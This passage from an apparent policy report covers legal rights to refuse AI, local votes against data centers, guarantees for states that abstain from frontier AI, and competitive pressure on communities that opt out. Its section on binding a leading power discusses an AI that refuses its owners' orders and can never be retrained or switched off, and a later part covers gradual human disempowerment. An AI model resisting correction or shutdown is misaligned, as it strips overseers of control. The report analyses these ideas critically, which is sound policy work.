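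France's highest administrative court ruled similarly in June 2022. It allowed the government to make foreigners apply online for residence permits, but required another route for people who couldn't manage the online process. Both rulings protect people who are unable to use a technology. They do much less for people who could use it but would rather not, a group that includes most people who refuse AI.

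A recent EU directive on financial services sold at a distance lets customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person, whether or not they are able to use the tool. The rules apply from June 19, 2026, and customers can ask before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterward. The right covers a loan or an insurance policy, but not a call to an airline about lost luggage.

### Labor agreements

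Workers have won some of the clearest rights to refuse AI by bargaining. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI software for their writing. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed, and studios had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. The actors' union won a rule that studios generally need an actor's consent to create a digital replica of them.

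Film writers had unusual bargaining power because they had a strong union and studios couldn't easily replace them. Their contract ran only until May 2026, so the union had to renegotiate these protections after less than three years. Freelance translators have no such contract, and American antitrust law may prevent freelancers from jointly refusing work that involves AI.

### What these rights don't reach

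Suppose each analyst on a team writes 10 reports a month. AI lets most of them write 15, so the employer raises the target to 15. An analyst who refuses to use AI now falls a third short. If a manager dismisses them for missing the target, neither Article 22 nor a right to an offline life protects them, because a human made the decision for an ordinary reason.

A self-employed person faces the same pressure through prices, like the farmers in the imagined district. A bookkeeper who refuses AI has no legal claim against a rival who uses it to charge half as much.

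Opting out of AI's influence on public debate is even harder. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Raconteur, asks what opting out could mean when other people use AI to interact with you, for example to write fundraising emails. The article compares AI with handguns, because people can choose not to buy a gun but can't choose whether someone shoots them. A voter who has never used a chatbot is still governed by politicians whom others elected after reading AI-written messages.

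Consent to AI services is weak even when companies ask for it. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026), an essay for the research institute Data & Society, compares these services with medical research, where researchers must tell volunteers a study's purpose and risks, and volunteers can usually withdraw at any time. App users rarely read the terms. If they turn off location tracking in one app, a company may get their location from another app that needs it, such as a ride-hailing app. People who avoid smartphones altogether may lose touch with those around them.

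Kane thinks people can still set limits, and points to phone-free gatherings, office workers who resist AI and Californian drivers organizing against self-driving cars. Most of these examples involve groups, and people can lose less by opting out together than alone. Friends who agree to meet without phones lose very little, but a person who leaves a group chat misses its news.

### Could refusing AI deepen inequality?

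In *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (Undark, January 2026), Santa Fe Institute professors Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue that privileged students already use AI to write college essays, do homework and learn languages, so campaigners who persuade poorer communities to refuse it deny them the same help. They add that people who never use AI may be worse at noticing its errors or resisting manipulation by those who do use it.

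Moore and Ogbunu compare refusing AI with abstinence-only sex education, which doesn't reduce teenage pregnancy. They think an absolute stance on AI will fail too, because billions of people can easily get something that improves their daily lives. They want people to demand "ownership and control, not abstinence". They also want public experts who are independent of AI companies to help communities decide whether and when to use AI.

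This is a good argument against telling everyone to refuse AI, but a weaker one against a legal right to refuse, which leaves anyone free to use AI. The comparison with sex education applies even less well to such a right. Abstinence-only education fails mainly because people don't abstain, whereas the right would serve people who are already abstaining from AI.

But a right to refuse AI could still lead to inequality in practice. If mostly old and poor people use the staffed counter, officials may let its lines grow because influential citizens never wait in them. Or human teachers and doctors might become a luxury, leaving poor families with AI whether they want it or not. The right would then matter most to people who couldn't afford to pay for human service. In either case, refusing is a real choice only if the human service is about as good as the automated one.

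### The votes of November 3

Some Americans have tried to block data centers rather than restrict how AI is used. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first US city to ban data centers by public vote, and only another vote can overturn the ban, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

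| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large centers only | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
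| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or a village's negotiating terms | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for developments including data centers. The votes were less restrictive than the total of 40 suggests. Nine of the measures had no legal force, including all seven in Illinois, and only 17 banned anything. Still, opposition was broad. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters voted against data centers and that citizens proposed more than half of the measures.

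Voters who opposed data centers gave mostly local reasons. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Others objected to air pollution, especially because developers often choose places where Black and Latino people live. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists water demand, land use and noise from cooling systems. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that some voters also worried about AI's rapid expansion. But someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still oppose a data center because of utility bills, so the results don't show how many people want less AI.

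### Attempts to override local refusals

Local refusals can fail easily, as two did in Texas. Hill County dropped its moratorium in June after a developer sued it for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune. Hood County withdrew its own proposal when state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general whether counties had the power to pass one. Bettencourt also plans to challenge a ban in the city of San Marcos under a 2025 state law that restricts indefinite moratoriums.

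Maine towns turned to ballot measures after Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, MultiState reports. Other state leaders have moved to restrict data centers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until officials had audited every data center that wanted to join the state's grid, according to The Texas Tribune. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) therefore argues that state governments are unlikely to help the industry by overriding local bans.

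The federal government is more sympathetic to developers. President Trump condemned New York's moratorium in July (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*), and in August he wrote that communities rejecting data centers would "end up being backwards and poor". Congress could override local rules, as it did for some telecommunications zoning in 1996. But the president's party is divided on this. In June, Republican congressman Rob Bresnahan proposed a bill to protect towns from developers' lawsuits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development*).

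### When refusing a building slows AI

A company that can't build in one town can usually build in another. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas are in unincorporated areas, compared with 12% of existing ones. Texas cities can use zoning to keep a data center out, but counties typically can't. Cheap land may also explain part of the shift. Refusing a subsidy may not make a project move. Brazoria County rejected a tax break for a $3.5 billion campus that is still expected to go ahead, according to CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Moratoriums Spread as Backlash Grows*.

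The delay grows quickly as more towns refuse. Suppose a developer applies to one town at a time, and each refusal delays it by six months. If half of all towns refuse, the developer can expect one refusal before finding a site, a delay of six months. If 90% refuse, it can expect nine refusals, a delay of four and a half years. Applying to five towns at once would give it a 97% chance of at least one approval if half of all towns refuse, but only a 41% chance if 90% do.

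Refusals would therefore matter most if they covered the few places with enough spare electricity, or if whole states joined in. Campaigners in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need 25 megawatts or more, and 23 states allow citizens to put such measures on the ballot. Even then, companies could build abroad or set aside their existing computing power for training new models. Customers might face higher prices and slower service well before frontier research slowed down. Refusals in only one country could also benefit its rivals, unlike a limit that both sides had agreed to.

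### A workable right to live without AI

A town's ban on data centers does not help a resident whose bank, school or employer requires AI. A right that helped this person would have to cover the situations where refusing AI now has the worst consequences, and it would apply to anyone who preferred to avoid AI, even without a religious reason or a disability.

Public offices, hospitals, banks and utilities would offer a way to deal with a person, by telephone or on paper as well as face to face. They couldn't charge extra for it, and they would have to publish waiting times for both routes so people could see if the human one was getting worse. The right would apply only when people deal with AI directly. A patient could ask for a doctor instead of a chatbot, but couldn't demand that the hospital schedule its nurses without software.

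Schools would let families choose lessons and homework without AI, and would offer exams that don't require it. Lessons about AI would still be compulsory, which answers part of Moore and Ogbunu's objection.

Under a right to refuse AI, an employer couldn't dismiss someone merely for not using it if they did the job to the required standard. It is difficult to decide who should set that standard. The right would offer very little protection if the employer could raise the standard to whatever AI makes possible. But other workers and customers would have to make up the difference if it could never rise. A compromise would be to give existing employees several years' notice of a higher standard and pay for retraining if they couldn't meet it. The right would need an exception for jobs in which working without AI endangers other people.

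Anyone affected by an important decision made with AI could appeal to a person with the time and authority to change it. The reviewer would look at the case before seeing the AI's recommendation, since otherwise they might just agree with it. This would extend Article 22 to decisions in which a human officially can overrule the AI but seldom does.

The cost depends mainly on how many people use the right. Suppose an office handles a million cases a year, and each case costs $1 if AI handles it and $15 if a person does. If people ask for a human in 3% of cases, the extra cost is $420,000 a year, or 42 cents per case when spread across all cases. If they ask in 40% of cases, it is $5.6 million, or $5.60 per case. Charging only the people who refuse AI would cost them $14 each time, so only those who could afford the fee would be able to use the right.

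Taxes could pay for the human route in public services. Banks and utilities could spread the cost across all their customers, as businesses already do with wheelchair ramps. An ordinary shop or restaurant would not have to offer a human route as long as customers could easily go elsewhere. A rural office might have to keep a clerk for a few visitors a week, so small towns would need either more money per person or a clerk who traveled between them.

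## What guarantees abstaining states would need

A state that doesn't build frontier AI can't appeal to any authority strong enough to make the United States or China leave it alone, whereas a citizen who wants a human clerk can ask a court or parliament to make a bank provide one. Most states don't build frontier AI, though they didn't choose to abstain. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate.

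### What these states can regulate

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the European Union and countries such as Brazil, Japan and Kenya. None hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition, but all matter as markets or rule-makers. They have to govern models made by foreign companies that they "cannot license or tax".

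The researchers found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Only 22% were legally binding. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, and the European Union and Brazil together had more than half of the total. Ninety prohibitions concern how people use AI, while only 24 concern what a model can do. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings.

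The study leaves out military rules, and a rule's legal form doesn't always show how binding it is in practice. Japanese companies, for instance, tend to treat a ministry's guidance as an order. Still, a state with no AI developer can keep AI out of its own courts and schools much more easily than it can influence what the next model will be able to do.

### Leverage and its limits

Some of these states have things the great powers need. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states" and studies three. One of them, South Korea, makes much of the world's computer memory. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but its main ally is the United States, so it delays choosing between the two. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, South Korea obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving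 American equipment.

Singapore has undersea cables, large data centers and trusted technical standards. It works with each power on separate issues. These arrangements are easier to reverse than building a chip factory. India has used its position between rich and poor countries to change what international meetings discuss. When it hosted the 2023 G20 summit, it shifted the debate on AI toward economic development.

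None of the three is abstaining, and their influence has limits. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signaled that it might revoke South Korea's waivers from American export controls. South Korea could bargain over the controls but couldn't refuse them. A country that exports mainly coffee or copper would have even less to bargain with.

An abstaining state also cannot escape the effects of AI that other people use. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities. According to Leicht, the first list of users included no company or government outside the United States, and Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to expand it. ORF Middle East reports that in May a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume "early access to every frontier model". *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July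 Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. A hospital in an abstaining country could therefore face attackers with better AI than its defenders are allowed to use.

### Should they try to restrain the builders?

Many AI safety advocates want middle powers to use their laws and markets to make frontier development safer. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, 2026) argues that this doesn't work and does harm. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and a developer that found the rules too burdensome could ask the American government to retaliate. Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment have more power, but Leicht thinks they would wreck their own economies by using it to halt AI.

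The harm is partly to the safety movement's reputation. American advocates have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules. In middle powers, advocates ask governments with urgent problems of their own to use scarce bargaining power on a global goal. Leicht would rather they helped these countries defend against misuse and share in the economic gains.

Schwab and colleagues note that most of the rules they found already govern how people use AI, as Leicht recommends. Leicht's claim about harm is harder to test because it rests on a reading of the political mood. It is also a weaker objection to guarantees for abstaining states, because a government that asks Washington not to coerce it is pursuing its own national interest, not telling an American company how to train a model.

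Leicht would object to abstention for a different reason if it meant refusing to use AI as well as to build it. *Import Imperatives* (Leicht, 2026) argues that a responsible middle power shouldn't give up access to frontier AI, because a country that did so might still grow richer by today's standards while losing any say in a world that others were changing much faster.

### Three guarantees

For abstention to be bearable, a state would need protection from attack and coercion. A promise not to invade wouldn't be enough, because a country with far better AI could still shut down the state's power grid or threaten to withhold a vital service. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that relying on American or Chinese AI could narrow a country's real choices even if it remains formally sovereign.

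An abstaining state would also need access to the benefits of AI. A state that uses foreign AI could ask for the same terms as American customers, notice before any cutoff, and a working copy of a recent model on its own computers. A state that refuses AI would have more use for its results, such as new medicines, epidemic warnings, and fixes for software flaws that AI has found.

The last guarantee is respect for territory and domestic law. If a state banned AI tutors, foreign companies would have to keep theirs out, and other governments couldn't treat the ban as an unfair trade barrier. The state could also limit how much land foreigners could buy, so that people made rich by AI couldn't buy up its land.

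A leading power might agree to guarantees while it is still unsure of winning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If a country's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it has, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

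An abstaining state has no chance of winning the race, so it can't bargain by offering to give up that chance. It needs the great powers to include all states in an agreement they make for their own benefit, or it needs something else to offer. The great powers would at first run the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, so other states would have little say in its terms.

Forethought has published a plan for middle powers that have something to offer. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support to the United States in return for access to frontier AI, and would turn to China if the United States refused. They could also host data centers, invest in the leading companies and demand switches that would let them disable American data centers if the United States cut them off. The plan conflicts with Leicht's view that using chip leverage would be ruinous. The threat could work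 without being carried out, but only if the United States believed that the middle powers would follow through.

Acting together would help, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues for middle powers, drawing on earlier cyber crises. Middle powers could even build a frontier model together. Reed cites Leicht's estimate that this would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. But finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no business case, and a state that joined would no longer be abstaining.

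### What earlier abstainers received

States that gave up nuclear weapons received versions of all three guarantees.

| Agreement | What the abstaining states gave up | What they were promised |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Peaceful nuclear technology, and negotiations on disarmament |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones, since 1967 | Having nuclear weapons anywhere in their region | No nuclear attack or threat of one, from powers that ratify a protocol |
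| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | The Soviet warheads left in Ukraine | Respect for borders, no use of force and no economic coercion |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty recognizes five of these as nuclear powers. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency also helps poorer members use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment, though it depends heavily on voluntary contributions for this.

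The treaty's promise of technology has been less reliable. The treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but supplier countries decide what to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The suppliers then agreed to restrict their most sensitive exports, even to states that had signed the treaty. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which hadn't signed. Abstaining states could face similar restrictions on AI, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also help someone attack it. A promise of specific medicines and software repairs would be harder to narrow later than a general promise of technology.

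The treaty itself doesn't protect members from attack. Nuclear-weapon-free zones offer some protection through protocols in which nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members. All five recognized nuclear powers have ratified the protocol for Latin America, but by 2025 none had signed the one for Southeast Asia, which had been open for 30 years. No nuclear power has used nuclear weapons against a zone member, but none has used them against anyone since 1945, so the protocols may not be the reason. The promise also covers only nuclear attack, so the United States didn't break it by invading Panama in 1989. A pledge not to attack abstaining states with "AI weapons" would likewise leave them open to attack by other means.

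Ukraine's experience is the most discouraging. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the means to launch them. Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, and by mid-1996 Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia. It also received fuel for its nuclear power plants. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

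The Budapest Memorandum offered Ukraine "assurances", a word American negotiators preferred because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. It required the signatories to consult if a dispute arose, but it set no penalty for a breach and named no body to impose one. The Security Council couldn't act against Russia's invasion because Russia had a veto. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but didn't send troops to fight. Ukraine had given up its warheads within two years in return for promises that had to last indefinitely. An abstaining state should avoid giving up anything it can't recover until the other side has given up something too.

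### How a leader might bind itself

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to destroy them as independent states. They want to make America safer, since a government that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it.

In their model, a leader gains V by trampling its rival and loses m if it breaks a promise not to. An aggressive leader keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If trampling is worth 100 and the leader would lose only 30 in reputation, the promise is worthless. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help, because the money is gone whether or not the leader tramples its rival, so an aggressive leader would also spend it to keep its rival calm.

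This is why a decisive lead makes commitment difficult. V becomes very large, while m may shrink because a dominant country no longer needs other countries' good opinion. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government that sincerely promises restraint today changes its mind, or loses an election, once domination becomes possible.

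But adversaries don't need complete reassurance. Suppose a rival would lose 30 in a preventive war and 100 if it were trampled. It does better to wait if the chance of being trampled is below 30%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would get one and a 60% chance that America would then use it, its chance of being trampled is 15%, so it waits. If it becomes certain that the advantage is possible and that America would get it, the chance rises to 60%. America would then have to convince the rival that the chance was below 30%.

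Patell and Guest consider several ways to do this. The last three in the table are speculative.

| Mechanism | How it would restrain the leader | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Breaking them costs reputation | A dominant state may not care |
| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | Legislators can object | The law may not cover an AI attack |
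| Rules on sovereignty in AI systems | The AI refuses to help with trampling | Someone retrains or replaces it |
| Escrow | A third party holds assets and keeps them if the leader attacks | The leader takes them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack | Someone deceives their sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike disables the leader's own data centers or weapons | A false alarm triggers it |

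Small details in the wording of a guarantee would matter. A 2014 American bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An AI attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers, so a guarantee that used this definition might not cover it.

Patell and Guest suggest holding AI chips in escrow in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely for as long as America kept its promise, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. But rapid growth would make the deposit less effective, because one worth 5% of annual national output would be worth only 0.5% after the economy had grown tenfold.

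The most complete commitment would be an AI that refused to help trample anyone, whatever its owners ordered. It would have to ensure that every later system refused too, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. Forethought makes a similar proposal for middle powers and sees the same difficulty. To be bound, the United States would have to hand military and political power to an AI that it could never retrain or switch off. Verifying this would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than checking software.

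*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares such "sovereignty guarantees" with "balance of power" guarantees, which would use controls built into AI hardware to stop any state from getting too far ahead. Some balance-of-power guarantees would be easier to build and more likely to satisfy every state concerned, but they would require the leader to give up much more. They would also protect abstaining states only indirectly, since two evenly matched powers could agree to divide smaller countries between them.

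Patell and Guest's argument has another gap when applied to abstaining states, a case it wasn't meant to address. The United States has a reason to reassure China because China could start a terrible war. A small country without nuclear weapons poses no such threat, so it would benefit only if the leading country made its promise to everyone.

### A sketch of an international protected status

The agreement sketched here is original to this report and combines features of the nuclear treaties with the escrow idea. It would cover both states that abstain and communities that opt out, which need different kinds of protection.

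| | Abstaining state | Community inside a state |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies its status | An inspection agency like the IAEA | An independent commission, after a secret ballot of adult members |
| What it must do | Train no frontier models and admit inspectors | Let members leave, teach children about life outside and build no dangerous AI |
| What it receives | The three guarantees | Secure land, essential services without AI and a share of the benefits |
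| Who monitors | The agency, which also hears the state's complaints | A resident monitor whom any member can approach in private |
| What a violation triggers | Automatic payment from the violator's deposit, then sanctions | An order to repair the harm, then payment from the host state's deposit |

Neither the host government nor a community's leaders would certify the community, because the government might be threatening it and the leaders could claim to speak for members who disagree. Peoples who avoid all contact can't hold a ballot, so the commission would recognize them from evidence gathered at a distance, as Brazil does now.

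Penalties would take effect unless members voted to stop them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. Under the new agreement, a panel of judges from uninvolved countries would have 30 days to confirm the violation before any penalty began, since an automatic penalty for a false accusation could start a crisis.

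The deposit would have to be large. Suppose coercing one small state is worth $20 billion to a leading power, and the panel would confirm the violation 80% of the time. Deterring the power would then take a deposit of at least $25 billion. One deposit of that size couldn't protect 50 states, because a power that expected to lose it for coercing one state might as well coerce them all. Each state would need its own $25 billion deposit, for a total of $1.25 trillion. Leading powers could provide much of this as chips that they kept using remotely. The chips would be spread among several host countries so that they would be difficult to seize all at once.

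Even so, a power with a decisive advantage might take back its chips and ignore the panel. The agreement would therefore have to start while the leading powers still needed other countries' chips, markets and cooperation. It would be most useful against pressure short of conquest, such as a threat to cut off medicines unless a country changes its laws.

Many governments would accept the protections for states but reject those for communities. China objects to outside scrutiny of how it treats minorities, and the United States hasn't ratified the main convention on indigenous peoples' rights. The rules for communities could go in an optional protocol, like the ones nuclear powers sign for each nuclear-weapon-free zone. A government that refused it could still join the rest of the agreement, but its communities would have to rely on domestic law.

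## Can protected ways of life last under continued competition?

A treaty might keep armies and companies off a community's land, but outsiders would go on inventing things and getting richer. This would make little difference over a few years, but after a century the community might be so much weaker than its neighbors that they would lose almost nothing by breaking the treaty.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a historical precedent in which farmers outcompeted hunter-gatherers. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though farming was worse for their health. Nobody chose this outcome, and no Stone Age authority could have prevented it. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary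 future", in which competition produces a result that almost nobody would have chosen.

### How competition could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines two ways this could happen again. The first involves uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a human brain and running it as software. Uploaded people copy themselves and start buying mental skills instead of keeping their own. They rent arithmetic when they do their accounts, hire a language module to express their thoughts, and eventually pay other software to run their personal lives. An upload that insists on thinking for itself may enjoy the work, but more efficient uploads outcompete it. In the end the economy might consist of specialized modules that produce enormous wealth, with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

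In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humor, love, games, art, friendship and raising children because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If success came to depend only on output, workers who spent time on these things would be at a disadvantage. Software workers could also multiply very quickly, since a copy doesn't need to grow up. If one worker in a million gave up all leisure, and the ratio of such workers to the rest doubled each year, they would make up about half the workforce after 20 years.

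Play might survive if it remained useful for showing off. People dance, joke and write poetry partly to display intelligence or health, and a future mind might do the same. Bostrom has several doubts about this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which software wouldn't need. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind and certify its abilities using fewer resources than a display would take, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on whether a borrower wears an expensive watch. The displays that survived might also not be worth having, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for status by destroying their own property.

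People in rich countries have plenty of leisure and far fewer children than they could support, so competition does not seem to have forced them to live as efficiently as possible. Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Human desires evolved in different conditions, and human reproduction is slow, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Assadi adds that technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient customs before the next change arrives. If technology stopped advancing, competition could have time to eliminate them. Neither writer predicts that this will happen, but Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition will keep favoring what people value.

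### Surviving with a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose a competition. It may run out of resources and die out, as most foragers did. Or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of the world's people and wealth keeps falling.

Imagine a group that owns 1% of the world's capital. Its capital grows by 5% a year, and everyone else's grows by 10%.

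| | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's wealth, compared with the start | 1 | 11.5 times | 132 times |
| Group's share of all capital | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Outsiders' wealth for each dollar the group owns | $99 | About $1,000 | About $10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to countries that grow at different speeds, but a small community starts with much less. Bostrom considers even the second kind of defeat a disaster, because faster-growing rivals would use up resources, on Earth and in space, that could have supported better lives. A village that only wants to keep its own valley wouldn't mind rivals using resources elsewhere, unless its falling share eventually led it to lose the valley.

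What the group can buy depends mostly on its absolute wealth. After 50 years it is more than 11 times richer and can buy much more food and medicine than before. But the supply of land is nearly fixed, and if land prices rise in line with the world's total wealth, they'll be about 116 times as high. A family in the group that once earned $50,000 and paid $1,000 in property tax would earn about $573,000 and owe $116,000. After 100 years, the tax would be about twice the family's income. The family could lose its farm even though it was no poorer by any ordinary measure and nobody had broken the law.

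Relative wealth matters even more if outsiders do break the law. At the start, they would have to spend about 1% of their wealth to match everything the group owned, but after 50 years they would need only 0.1%. Generosity would also become cheaper, since a gift of 0.1% of their wealth would double the group's. Absolute wealth can therefore keep a group comfortable as long as others respect its property and limit its taxes, but it can't guarantee that they will.

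Bostrom gives three reasons why markets alone might not protect such a group. Stronger competitors could rob it, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Its members' values could change over the generations. And people who would like the group to survive might each leave others to pay for it. If a million people each valued a community's survival at $10, a total of $10 million, they might still fail to raise the $5 million it needed, because no single person's $10 would decide the outcome.

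### Three conditions that could stop the pressure

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Strong coordination among separate powers could have the same effect. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors.

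Competitors can coordinate without a government when they can watch each other. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors or jointly built machines that enforce treaties might someday let states do something similar. But technology could also make deception easier. In a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, the winning program looked like honest inspection software but could count an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

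Assadi estimates the danger by multiplying the chances that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. If an evolutionary future is certain in that case, its overall chance is at least 18%. It could be higher, because a world government might fail to control the competition. These figures assume that humanity survives. A 10% chance of extinction first would lower the 18% to about 16%.

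On the same numbers, the other 82% combines a 40% chance of a world government, a 24% chance of strong coordination without one, and an 18% chance that only a defensive advantage holds. A small community's chance of survival could be lower than 82%, because a world government or a group of coordinating powers might not protect it. If they protected small communities half the time, the community's chance would be 50%, with 32% from those two conditions and 18% from defense.

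Defensive advantage matters most to small communities because it depends least on what powerful outsiders want. A village can't create a world government and would have little say in one. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the sea protected the inhabitants, without any promise from outsiders, until farming societies had ships that could reach them. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering and drive visitors away, but they now depend on an Indian law that forbids outsiders to land.

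The Andamanese also didn't need to sell anything. A community that could stop every drone and hacker might still fail because outsiders undersold its farmers, so it would need to be largely self-sufficient. The easiest way to make a small group safe may be to give it a very destructive weapon. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than the size of its economy suggests. If every village had that kind of protection, each could also threaten its neighbors. Defenses that can't serve as weapons, such as secure software or protection against germs, would be much safer to spread.

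### If the powerful no longer need other people

Some protected communities have bargaining power because they supply something their hosts need, as the Amish did with milk in Pennsylvania. AI could take this kind of power away from nearly everyone, in a process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labor and thought, the economy, culture and the state could all run with little human involvement. Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. People could lose control this way even if no AI tried to seize power.

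*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticizes *Position*. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the machines and receive the income from them, governments could tax anything that AIs earned, and human customers would still decide which films and ideas to pay for. It adds that only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, so they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power and then agree to compete less. If AI does what its owners want, the post considers the disempowerment of all humans about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few of them.

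A community without AI would own almost none of the capital and have nothing that the owners of capital needed. Its future might depend on whether a few very rich people liked it. One sympathetic owner could easily pay for its survival, but the community would find it very hard to resist an owner who wanted its land.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes an improved version of the argument it criticizes. It describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and a culture that rewards people for handing more decisions to AI, even when the AI wastes resources on things its owners don't value. People who get ahead this way adopt beliefs that justify it. More careful people use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. This would be one reason for the group's slower growth in the wealth example.

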